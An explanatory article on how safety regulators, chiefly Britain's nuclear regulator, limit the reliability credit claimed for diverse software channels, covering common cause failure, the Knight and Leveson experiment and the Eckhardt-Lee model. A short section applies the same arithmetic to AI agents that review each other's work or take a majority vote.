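# How safety regulators limit credit for software diversity, and what that implies for AI agents

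## Diverse software channels and the reliability claimed for them

Software diversity is the practice of writing two or more programs for the same safety function in different ways, in the hope that they will not fail together. Designers have used it in railway signalling and in the flight controls of the Airbus A320 family. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* and found that diverse programs clearly do better than a single one, but that there was no agreement on how much better. Regulators have to settle that question in practice when they decide how much credit to give, which is the improvement in reliability, or the relaxation of requirements, that they accept for a design feature. In nuclear power, aviation and general industry, the credit for diverse software is much smaller than simple arithmetic would suggest.

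### A protection system with two channels

Most of the theory uses the example of an emergency shutdown at a dangerous plant, such as a nuclear reactor. The protection system takes no action while the plant runs normally, but it must shut the plant down when a temperature or pressure goes out of bounds. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. A channel is a complete path from inputs to action that can shut the plant down by itself, with its own sensors, computer, program and shutdown mechanism. In a one-out-of-two system, either of two channels can shut the plant down, so the system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. Engineers call this a joint failure.

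Such a system is usually measured by its probability of failure on demand, or pfd, the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs. A pfd of 10⁻³ means one failure in a thousand demands on average. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to have a pfd of 10⁻⁴. A plant's operator defends a figure like this in a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

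Littlewood and colleagues treat a demand as the whole course of an event, including the temperatures, pressures and flow rates at each successive scan of the sensors. There are therefore far too many possible demands to test them all. If engineers knew which demands a program would get wrong and how likely each of those was, they could add up the probabilities to get the pfd. They hardly ever know this, so they have to estimate the pfd.

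A redundant system has more than one channel, and the channels may be identical. Diversity means building the channels differently so that they are less likely to share faults. A project may give the same requirements to separate teams that work in isolation, or it may force differences by requiring each team to use a different programming language or test method. With functional diversity, the channels use different measurements or functions. For example, one may trip the reactor based on pressure and the other based on temperature.

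This effort is aimed at common cause failure, in which two or more channels fail from one shared cause. That cause might be the loss of a shared power supply, a fire in a room that houses both channels, or a single mistake in the design or maintenance of both. *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives redundancy as the remedy for random failure, and diversity and physical separation as the remedies for common cause failure. Two channels can also fail together by coincidence, through unrelated faults. Either way, neither channel shuts the reactor down, so the system's pfd has to include every joint failure.

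### Identical hardware and identical programs

Identical spares protect against hardware failure because hardware fails more or less at random. When a relay corrodes or a power supply burns out, an identical unit beside it will probably last a while longer. Software doesn't wear out, but it can have systematic faults, which are faults of specification, design or code that cause failure every time their triggering conditions occur. Every copy of a program has the same faults. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, conclude that identical copies given identical inputs offer no protection against this kind of failure. If one copy has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, two copies running together also have a pfd of 10⁻³.

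It makes sense to attach a probability even to a fault that behaves predictably, because nobody can predict which demand the plant will produce next. Nobody can therefore predict whether the program will get that demand wrong.

Identical copies of a program sometimes behave differently when their inputs or internal states differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused, because many of them required a particular internal state and the two machines were seldom in the same one. Designers can't always count on this, however. When Ammann and Knight reran failed programs with slightly different inputs, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

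The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows how identical copies of software can fail together. The launcher carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. The main computer used one unit and would switch to the other, which ran as a standby, if the first failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a routine in both units converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, and about 37 seconds into the flight the number grew too large to fit. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, the earlier rocket from which the software came. The routine served no purpose after liftoff.

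Each unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The standby stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It misread a diagnostic pattern from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

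The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule is reasonable for a random failure, since the twin unit probably still works. On this flight it switched off two units whose hardware was working. A standby with different code might have saved the rocket, because another team might have guarded the conversion (the original engineers had guarded four of the seven variables at risk). But a second team would have worked from the same specification, which omitted Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown.

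The same pattern occurs outside rocketry. Ashmore and colleagues describe a failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company, in which a latent fault shut down the primary flight server and then the secondary server, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

### Multiplying the failure probabilities

Suppose that a designer replaces one of two identical programs with a diverse one, and that each channel by itself has a pfd of 10⁻³. The probability that both fail on a demand is the probability that channel A fails, multiplied by the probability that channel B fails given that A has failed:

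P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

If the failures are statistically independent, A's failure does not change the probability that B fails, so the last factor is just B's own pfd. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands then appear to make a system that fails once in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶).

Assuming that channels fail independently is attractive largely because it reduces testing. To show with 99% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand is no worse than 10⁻³, testers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure. The number grows in proportion as the target gets stricter, so demonstrating 10⁻⁶ directly would take about 4.6 million. If independence held, a few thousand tests on each of two channels would be enough. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002)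 calls the assumption "a tempting mathematical simplification" and points out that it would let engineers build arbitrarily reliable systems out of arbitrarily unreliable parts. For example, six channels that each fail one time in ten would also reach 10⁻⁶.

Without independence, the system's pfd may differ from the product of the channels' pfds. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, set out the full range, which runs from zero to the pfd of the better channel. The system's pfd is zero if channels A and B never fail on the same demand, and it equals the better channel's pfd if the worse channel fails whenever the better one does.

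In a million demands, two channels with a pfd of 10⁻³ will each fail about a thousand times.

| Demands in a million on which both channels fail | Share of A's failures on which B also fails | System pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | one in a thousand (independence) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | one in a hundred | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | one in ten | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | all | 10⁻³ |

If each of two channels fails on a thousand demands in a million, an engineer who claims 10⁻⁶ for the system is claiming that both channels fail together on only about one demand. If even one in ten of each channel's failures is shared, the system fails a hundred times as often as claimed.

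Separate development does not by itself justify such a claim, though the word "independent" can suggest that it does. Engineers call teams independent when they have not communicated, and call failures independent when a failure in one program makes a failure in the other no more likely. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate" use of the word in this field. The first kind of independence does not imply the second. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict, although combinations of them still did better on average than single programs.

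Some practitioners multiply the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) even though they know the channels may not fail independently, and rely on a margin to cover the difference. Littlewood and Povyakalo came across an example in discussions with engineers involved in licensing a one-out-of-two protection system that needed a pfd of 10⁻⁶ or better. The engineers put the channels' pfds at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² and multiplied them. They accepted that the channels might be somewhat dependent, but believed both figures were so pessimistic that the result would still err on the safe side. Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical, because the engineers were relying on pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about joint failure without estimating the size of either. If the better channel's pfd really is 10⁻⁴ and the other channel fails on every demand where the better one fails,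 the system's pfd is also 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the target.

### Who limits the claim

Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and standards bodies all limit how far claimants can rely on the product of the channels' failure probabilities, but in different ways. Nuclear regulators tend to set a claim limit, the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for a system, whatever the calculated figure. In ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the limit is 10⁻⁴ for any single computer-based system, unless better techniques one day support a lower figure. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades the rigour of development on a four-level scale, and a developer who combines two sufficiently independent elements can gain only one level. Aviation guidance gives no numerical credit. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, the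 degree of dissimilarity between programs is usually not measurable, as Ashmore and colleagues note, so developers mostly use dissimilar programs as extra protection on top of the ordinary assurance work. Littlewood and colleagues describe limits on the credit for redundancy as rules of thumb that an industry agrees are cautious enough, but that may have no solid scientific basis. They add that there is comparatively little experience on which to base this agreement for software.

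### The same arithmetic for AI agents

Builders of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps, have begun to combine models in much the same way. In 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub gave its coding agent a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a model from a different family, so a GPT model checks a Claude model's work. It later added the reverse arrangement (GitHub, 2026). A mistake gets through only if the first model makes it and the second misses it, which is close to the logic of a one-out-of-two system. GitHub calls the second model an "independent reviewer" and reports gains on a coding benchmark, but it gives no failure probability for the pair.

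*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates an error rate for such a combination. Its system gives the same small task to several language models and takes the majority answer. With five agents that each err 5% of the time, the calculated error rate falls to 0.11%. This figure assumes that agents err independently, so that two err together with probability p × p, where p is the error rate of one. Patel and colleagues justify the assumption by the different random seeds and sampling settings of each run, though they also consider correlated errors. Different seeds help with errors that vary from run to run, much as a spare relay helps with wear, but not with a mistake that a model makes every time.

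Using different models should help more, but Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that even agents on different base models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. Anyone who wants to rely on several AI agents must therefore decide, as regulators already do for ordinary programs, how much of the reliability calculated by multiplying failure probabilities to accept when nobody can show that the channels fail independently.

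## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Early advocates of diverse software expected teams working separately to make different mistakes, and some calculated reliability as though the programs would fail independently. Their technique, N-version programming, runs several versions of a program side by side and usually takes the majority answer. It stayed mostly within safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

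### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and each student wrote a program from it alone.

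The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students had to write in Pascal but otherwise chose their own methods. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to every student.

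Each student had fifteen sample inputs with the right answers for debugging. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a new set for each program, because a shared set would have filtered the same faults out of every version. In the summer of 1984 they ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 intermediate and final results differed. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar, so they estimated that a million cases corresponded to about twenty years of use.

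Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, or just under 1% of them. However, many of the failures were on cases where other programs also failed.

| Versions that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

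Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on only about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs of versions failed together much more often than others. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, about two would have coincided, but 325 did. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on all of those cases. A one-out-of-two system made from versions 8 and 20 would therefore have failed exactly as often as version 8 alone, even though the two programmers studied on opposite sides of the United States.

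Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those cases.

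Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. The specification, which researchers had already corrected during an earlier experiment, caused neither mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested two possible reasons why the programs shared so many faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Programmers may also make many unrelated mistakes, but compilers and tests catch most of those and miss the common misconceptions.

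### The dispute with Avizienis

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an early proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the students' methods a "casual programming process" and said that 200 acceptance cases were too few. They also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was only six pages long. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

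The critics also had their own experiment, in which six teams at UCLA wrote flight-control programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair. Avizienis and his former student Michael Lyu presented this as a different result from Knight and Leveson's.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, whereas a system's reliability depends on failures that coincide. In their own programs, apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. They found no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. As for quality, their students' programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, which was better than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also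 argued that UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves programmers less room to differ. They agreed, however, that their own procedures would not have been good enough for life-critical software.

A later NASA experiment settled the main point in their favour. A group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also had to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the programs' tasks was to detect faulty sensors. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes two quite different faults in that part of the code that tended to cause failures at the same moment. Both showed up when a sensor's status changed, because the function had little to do at other times.

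The critics were right that a better process helps. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment, run with the avionics company Rockwell, that followed a stricter version of the UCLA method and used much heavier acceptance tests. Only two similar faults arose during development, each in at most two of the twelve versions, and eleven versions ended with no known faults. A stricter process leaves fewer faults for two versions to share, but the remaining failures may not be independent.

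### Faults that begin in the requirements

Knight and Leveson's students worked from an unusually clean specification, but the Project on Diverse Software used an ordinary one. Bishop, Esp and colleagues reviewed the project in *PODS* (1986) for the British, Norwegian and Finnish institutions that ran it. Three teams of experienced programmers, one in each country, wrote programs for a simple nuclear reactor protection system, with good quality control.

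Bishop recounts that when the project ran the three finished programs against each other, it found seven faults, all from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements and none from design or coding. Five of them affected only one version, because the teams had interpreted the unclear passages differently. The other two each affected two versions. Separate teams therefore gave some protection against a vague specification, but only where they interpreted it differently.

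Running versions against each other exposes only faults that make their outputs differ, so the comparison also missed a fault that the supposedly perfect originals shared. An incorrect acceptance test had let it through, and a follow-up project found it by cross-checking the originals against newer programs.

In a larger experiment with twenty versions, ambiguities in the specification also caused the two difficult faults that versions shared. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* lists 61 distinct faults, seven of which were similar across versions. Most of the seven were trivial and would have been easy to find with proper testing.

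### Thousands of competition programs

The largest body of evidence comes from the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically marks programs submitted from around the world. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, then 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications.

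The large number of programs made it possible to study how the value of a second version changes with the quality of the first. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis on the same collection, reports that unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable programs, using a pair instead of a single version cut the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average.

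A hundredfold gain is large, but reliable programs would gain even more if their failures were independent. If each version had a pfd of 10⁻², a pair would then fail 100 times less often than one version. If each had a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the pair would fail 10,000 times less often. This is probably what Ashmore and colleagues have in mind when they cite an earlier paper on these programs for the conclusion that extra versions help less as the versions improve. Safety-critical projects use highly reliable versions, for which multiplying the pfds is most misleading.

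Van der Meulen and Revilla also tested whether writing the two versions in different languages helped. People made somewhat different mistakes in each language (they were more likely to get a "for" loop wrong in C than in Pascal, for example), but the extra gain from mixing C, C++ and Pascal was small.

### What student and hobby code can show

Student programs can refute the general claim that separately developed programs fail independently, because one clear counterexample is enough. But they can't show how strongly the failures of industrial programs depend on each other. Knight and Leveson's longest program had 1,004 lines, and 21 of the 27 students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. The Online Judge programs are also small, and the programmers could keep resubmitting until the website accepted an answer, which is very different from how a company debugs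 a protection system.

It isn't clear whether programs written by professionals would fail together more or less often. Knight and Leveson thought students might make more random errors, in which case professional programs would fail together more often. Their most experienced programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Ashmore and colleagues point out that the rules of rigorous development, such as limits on code complexity, might also push programmers towards similar solutions.

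*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) shows how easily people can misuse the numbers from such experiments. It uses the 162 pairs that combine a Virginia version with an Irvine version from Knight and Leveson's data. The average pair failed about 64 times less often than the average single version, but about 30 times more often than independence would predict. An engineer might apply either ratio to a new project. If both versions were 100 times more reliable than the students' programs, the first ratio would give the pair a probability of failure on demand of about 10⁻⁷, and the second about 10⁻⁹. No theory establishes which ratio to use, or whether either would hold.

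Ashmore and colleagues provide some evidence from professional programmers. They describe a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines, built to normal commercial standards, in which a second version took over whenever the first one's output failed a check. The system dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures. Cutting failures to about a quarter is useful, but far less than the thousandfold reduction that people calculate by multiplying small probabilities. The check and the recovery mechanism were also imperfect, so the remaining failures reflect more than the dependence between the versions.

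### Eckhardt and Lee's model

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. Their model, which Littlewood and colleagues set out in their review, starts from the idea that some demands are harder to handle correctly than others.

A team could write many different programs for a given specification, some more likely than others. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this distribution fails on x. If a thousand teams each wrote a program and 100 of the programs failed on a particular demand, its difficulty would be about 0.1.

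Now suppose that two teams work with no contact of any kind, so that their programs amount to two independent draws from the population. For any particular demand x, the chance that both programs fail is

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

So far the failures are independent. But nobody knows which demand the plant will produce next, so the calculation has to average over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. If E stands for that average, a single version has an expected pfd of E[θ], and the expected probability of joint failure is

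P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance, which here measures how much difficulty varies between demands. E[θ]² is the figure an engineer would get by assuming independence and multiplying the two expected pfds. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so in any realistic case the expected joint failure probability is higher than E[θ]².

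Suppose the difficulty is 0.1 on 1% of demands and zero on the rest. A single version has an expected pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Two versions both fail on the same demand with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two pfds would give 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low.

Before the first program fails, the chance that the second will fail on the same demand is one in a thousand. If the first program does fail, the demand must be one of the hard 1%, and the second program fails on one in ten of those. Even if the two teams have no contact, their programs are more likely to fail together because they face the same demand.

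The same pfd of 10⁻³ can lead to very different joint failure probabilities, depending on how concentrated the difficulty is.

| Share of demands that are difficult | Difficulty of those demands | Expected pfd of one version | Expected joint failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row every team fails on the same demands, and a second version is worthless.

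The model may also explain why the failures of good programs depart further from independence than those of bad ones. Suppose better testing shrinks the difficult region from 1% of demands to 0.1%, but each remaining hard demand still causes one program in ten to fail. Each version's expected pfd falls to 10⁻⁴, and the joint failure probability falls to 10⁻⁵. Adding a second version still cuts the system's failure probability by a factor of ten, but the joint failure probability is now a thousand times what independence would predict, instead of a hundred.

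A program's logic can make some inputs more likely to cause failure, even when people don't misunderstand them. In the follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the reactor programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused joint failures. Bishop describes groups of faults that had nothing obvious in common but showed almost the same degree of dependence. The cause was a logical OR near the output. If a program trips the reactor when any one of several conditions is true, an error in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. Both programs receive the same plant inputs, so their errors can reach the output at the same time.

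If those other conditions are all false on one demand in a hundred, the visible failures will coincide about a hundred times as often as independence predicts, even if the internal errors in the two programs are independent. The arithmetic is the same as in the example above, but here the logic of the task determines the hard 1%. Bishop notes that the missile problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment contained many ORs, so it may have been close to a worst case for this effect. The NASA programs had few ORs, but shared faults still limited how much they gained from diversity.

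### Littlewood and Miller's extension

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population of programs. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption. If a project makes one team use method A and the other use method B (different languages or different kinds of testing, for instance), each method has its own population of likely programs and so its own difficulties, θA(x) and θB(x). For one particular demand, the chance that both programs fail is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over demands, it becomes

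P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the demands that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. Two programs, one written with each method, would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

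For example, suppose that each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of demands and zero elsewhere. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability (0.01 × 0.1)² = 10⁻⁶. If the methods share no hard demands, the programs never fail together. If they share half of their hard demands, the programs fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.1² = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the figure for independence. To get down to 10⁻⁶, the methods could share only one in a hundred of their hard demands. Two methods can therefore match or beat independence, but only if their weaknesses are almost entirely different.

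In practice, two versions sometimes have faults that never make them fail on the same input. Bishop reports that in the reactor programs, one version's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the corresponding fault in the other always produced a wrong 0, so at least one of the two outputs was always right. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulties from two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in the other set, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Functional diversity does not remove the problem, since the designers of the two channels may still find the same situations difficult.

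Using two methods can help even when the covariance is positive. If two programs written with method A would be as reliable on average as two written with method B, then a pair with one from each is at least as reliable, and more reliable if some inputs are harder for one method than for the other. But a very different method may also be much worse, in which case a project could do better with two versions from the good method than with one from each.

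### Forcing diversity without knowing the better method

Project managers seldom know in advance which method will produce better programs, so Popov and colleagues asked whether it still makes sense to force teams to use different methods.

They count a system as successful if it meets a required pfd. Let qA be the probability that the better method, A, produces a program that misses the requirement, and let qB be the same probability for method B. They assume a true one-out-of-two system and independent developments, meaning that the quality of one program does not help predict the quality of the other. This is a much weaker assumption than independent failures, since two bad programs may still fail on exactly the same demands.

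Popov and colleagues in fact assume the worst on that point. A pair is certain to meet the requirement if at least one of its programs does, because the pair can never have a higher pfd than its better member. In the worst case, whenever one program fails, the less reliable one fails too, so a pair of inadequate programs is always inadequate. If the project forces one team to use A and the other to use B, the chance of an inadequate pair is then at most

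qA × qB

If the teams choose for themselves, and each picks A with probability α, the corresponding figure is

(α × qA + (1 − α) × qB)²

Comparing the two expressions shows that free choice gives the better worst case only if

α > 1 / (1 + √(qA/qB))

If method A is a tenth as likely as method B to produce an inadequate program, letting the teams choose freely is better than forcing them to use different methods only when they choose A more than 76% of the time. If the teams are equally likely to choose either method, forcing them to use different ones is never worse.

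With qA = 0.02 and qB = 0.2, for instance, forcing gives a worst-case chance of 0.4% that the pair is inadequate, while free choice with even odds gives about 1.2%. Free choice does worse because it sometimes produces two programs from the worse method, which forcing rules out.

The argument changes if managers have good evidence about which method is better. In the same example, two programs from method A would have a worst-case chance of 0.04%, a tenth of the forced pair's. The managers would have to weigh that advantage against the hope that different methods will lead to different faults, and Popov and colleagues have no theory that predicts how much using different methods would help.

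An illustration of the result uses C and Pascal programs written for a mathematical problem in an open programming setting. It compares pairs drawn at random with pairs containing one program in each language. The worst-case calculation gave a 3.9% chance of a faulty pair for the random draw and 2.2% for the mixed pairs. The actual proportions were 2.3% and 1.6%. Mixed pairs did better, but by less than the worst-case figures suggested, because faulty programs in the random pairs more often happened to fail on different inputs.

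### Averages and particular pairs

Eckhardt and Lee's formula, like Littlewood and Miller's, gives an average over all the pairs of programs that the teams might have written, but a regulator has to decide about one pair that already exists. The terms in the formulas are also almost impossible to measure for a new project, because engineers would need many separately written programs for the same job to estimate the difficulty of even one demand, and a real project pays for only two.

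Individual pairs can have joint failure rates very far from the average. In Knight and Leveson's data, the 162 pairs with one version from each university averaged about 11 joint failures in a million cases, but 126 had none. Two pairs (versions 3 and 20, and versions 8 and 20) accounted for more than a third of the total. An assessor who applied the average to versions 8 and 20 would have underestimated their joint failure probability by a factor of about 30. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions also varied widely in reliability. On average they were about ten times more reliable than single versions, but Littlewood and colleagues note that some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

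An average can also understate the benefit of a second version. In a hypothetical example from Littlewood and colleagues, adding one only halves the average probability of failure on demand (pfd), from 10⁻³ to 0.5 × 10⁻³. But the pfd a developer can expect to achieve with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 10⁻² to 10⁻³, because a second version is especially useful when the first is unusually bad. This may be a good reason to choose diversity at the start of a project, but an assessor can't use it to judge whether a particular pair of finished programs is a good one.

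For two specific programs there is a similar formula:

pfd of the pair = PA × PB + Cov(ΩA, ΩB)

Here PA and PB are the two programs' probabilities of failure on demand. ΩA is 1 if program A fails on the next demand and 0 otherwise, and ΩB is defined the same way for program B. Testing each program separately can estimate PA and PB, but the covariance of ΩA and ΩB depends on which demands make both programs fail. If the engineers had a complete list of those demands, they could correct the faults. Without one, an assessor has to test the two programs together or accept a cautious bound on how often they fail together.

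## The numerical ceilings in nuclear regulation

Nuclear inspectors often have to judge a protection system without knowing how often its channels fail together, so ONR gives them claim limits to apply. The limit for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴, which affects plant design because some faults require protection that fails far less often.

### How much protection a plant needs

An operator works out the required pfd from the frequency of a fault and the harm it could do. For example, a fault could give people outside the site a radiation dose of more than one sievert, which is enough to cause radiation sickness. Under ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, any one type of fault should normally lead to an accident of that size less than once in ten million years. This is a tenth of the total frequency ONR calls broadly acceptable for such accidents, so one type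 of fault can't use up the whole allowance.

If the fault occurs about once a century (10⁻² a year), the protection needs a pfd of 10⁻⁵ to bring the accident frequency down to 10⁻⁷ a year. If the fault occurs once a decade, the protection needs a pfd of 10⁻⁶.

ONR expects more of the design as the required pfd falls.

| Combined pfd required | What ONR expects |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² or higher, for very rare faults | One channel of good quality |
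| 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | At least two redundant means of protection |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | Redundant means that are also diverse, with a detailed analysis of common cause failure |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | More redundant and diverse systems, and stricter analysis |

ONR advises designers to avoid depending on a pfd below 10⁻⁶ wherever they can, because common cause failure is so hard to rule out at that level. It also wants them to avoid relying on software alone for any pfd below 10⁻⁴.

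Hardware has a ceiling too. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the general standards its inspectors apply, require designers to address common cause failure explicitly wherever they rely on redundant or diverse parts for high reliability. The *Safety systems* guide sets 10⁻⁴ as the normal limit for a system without diversity, however many identical channels it has. In exceptional cases, inspectors may consider 10⁻⁵ after looking at redundancy, component quality, the number of known dangerous failure modes and the potential for common cause failure. These figures may change, since ONR extended the guide's life in December 2024 to allow time for consultation on a major update.

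### The limits for computer-based systems

A separate ONR guide covers computers. Its seventh issue, from December 2023, made no technical changes to the sixth, and ONR scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

Without a special justification, ONR lets an operator claim a pfd of only about 0.3 for a computer-based system, which means the safety case has to assume that the system fails on about three demands in ten. ONR chose 0.3 so that anyone who claims about 0.1, a modest figure in most industries, would clearly have to justify it. The justification consists of evidence of excellent work at every stage of development and a thorough examination of the finished software by people independent of the supplier.

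How far the claim can then go depends on the system's class, which reflects how much nuclear safety depends on it.

| Class | Claim that ONR initially expects | Lowest claim with strong enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

These figures are conservative, meaning the operator should have 95 to 99% confidence that the true pfd is no worse. ONR applies the same rules to chips that engineers configure with a hardware description language, a kind of code that specifies a circuit. Such a chip doesn't run a program in the usual sense, but its design can be as complex as software, so an operator can't avoid the limits by moving the logic from a processor to one of these chips.

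ONR also limits what operators can claim for several weak systems together. Many plants have what ONR calls safety-related systems, such as temperature controllers, which do an ordinary operating job but also help keep the plant safe. Suppose an operator identifies four of these and claims that each would stop nine out of ten faults of a certain kind. Multiplying the four failure probabilities of 0.1 gives 10⁻⁴, as good as the best computer-based protection system, even though none of the four was built to that standard.

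ONR allows about 10⁻¹ for all four systems combined. An operator who wants more credit may have to justify each one as though it were a safety system. The software in the four systems may share systematic faults, which are difficult to find. Also, if the safety case assumes that these systems stop almost every fault, the protection system behind them will appear to face very few demands. The operator might then put it in a lower class and build it to a lower standard.

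ONR gives even less credit to a safety system that shares components with another system, normally accepting a claimed pfd no lower than about 10⁻¹. If the safety system is part of the controller whose failure starts the accident, ONR gives it no credit unless the operator can show that the connection wouldn't stop it working.

### Where 10⁻⁴ came from

The limit for computers dates from a 1991 judgement by the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor. The history comes from *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear safety authorities. The British nuclear industry already claimed no better than 10⁻⁵ for redundant systems without diversity, and the inspectorate had to decide whether software could reach the same figure.

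The inspectorate decided that software could support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ if the operator met demanding requirements, including recognised standards, independent verification, thorough commissioning tests and an independent assessment of the final product. It thought that a claim of 10⁻⁵ could not practicably be demonstrated with the techniques of the time. For example, formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, were not yet strong enough for industrial use.

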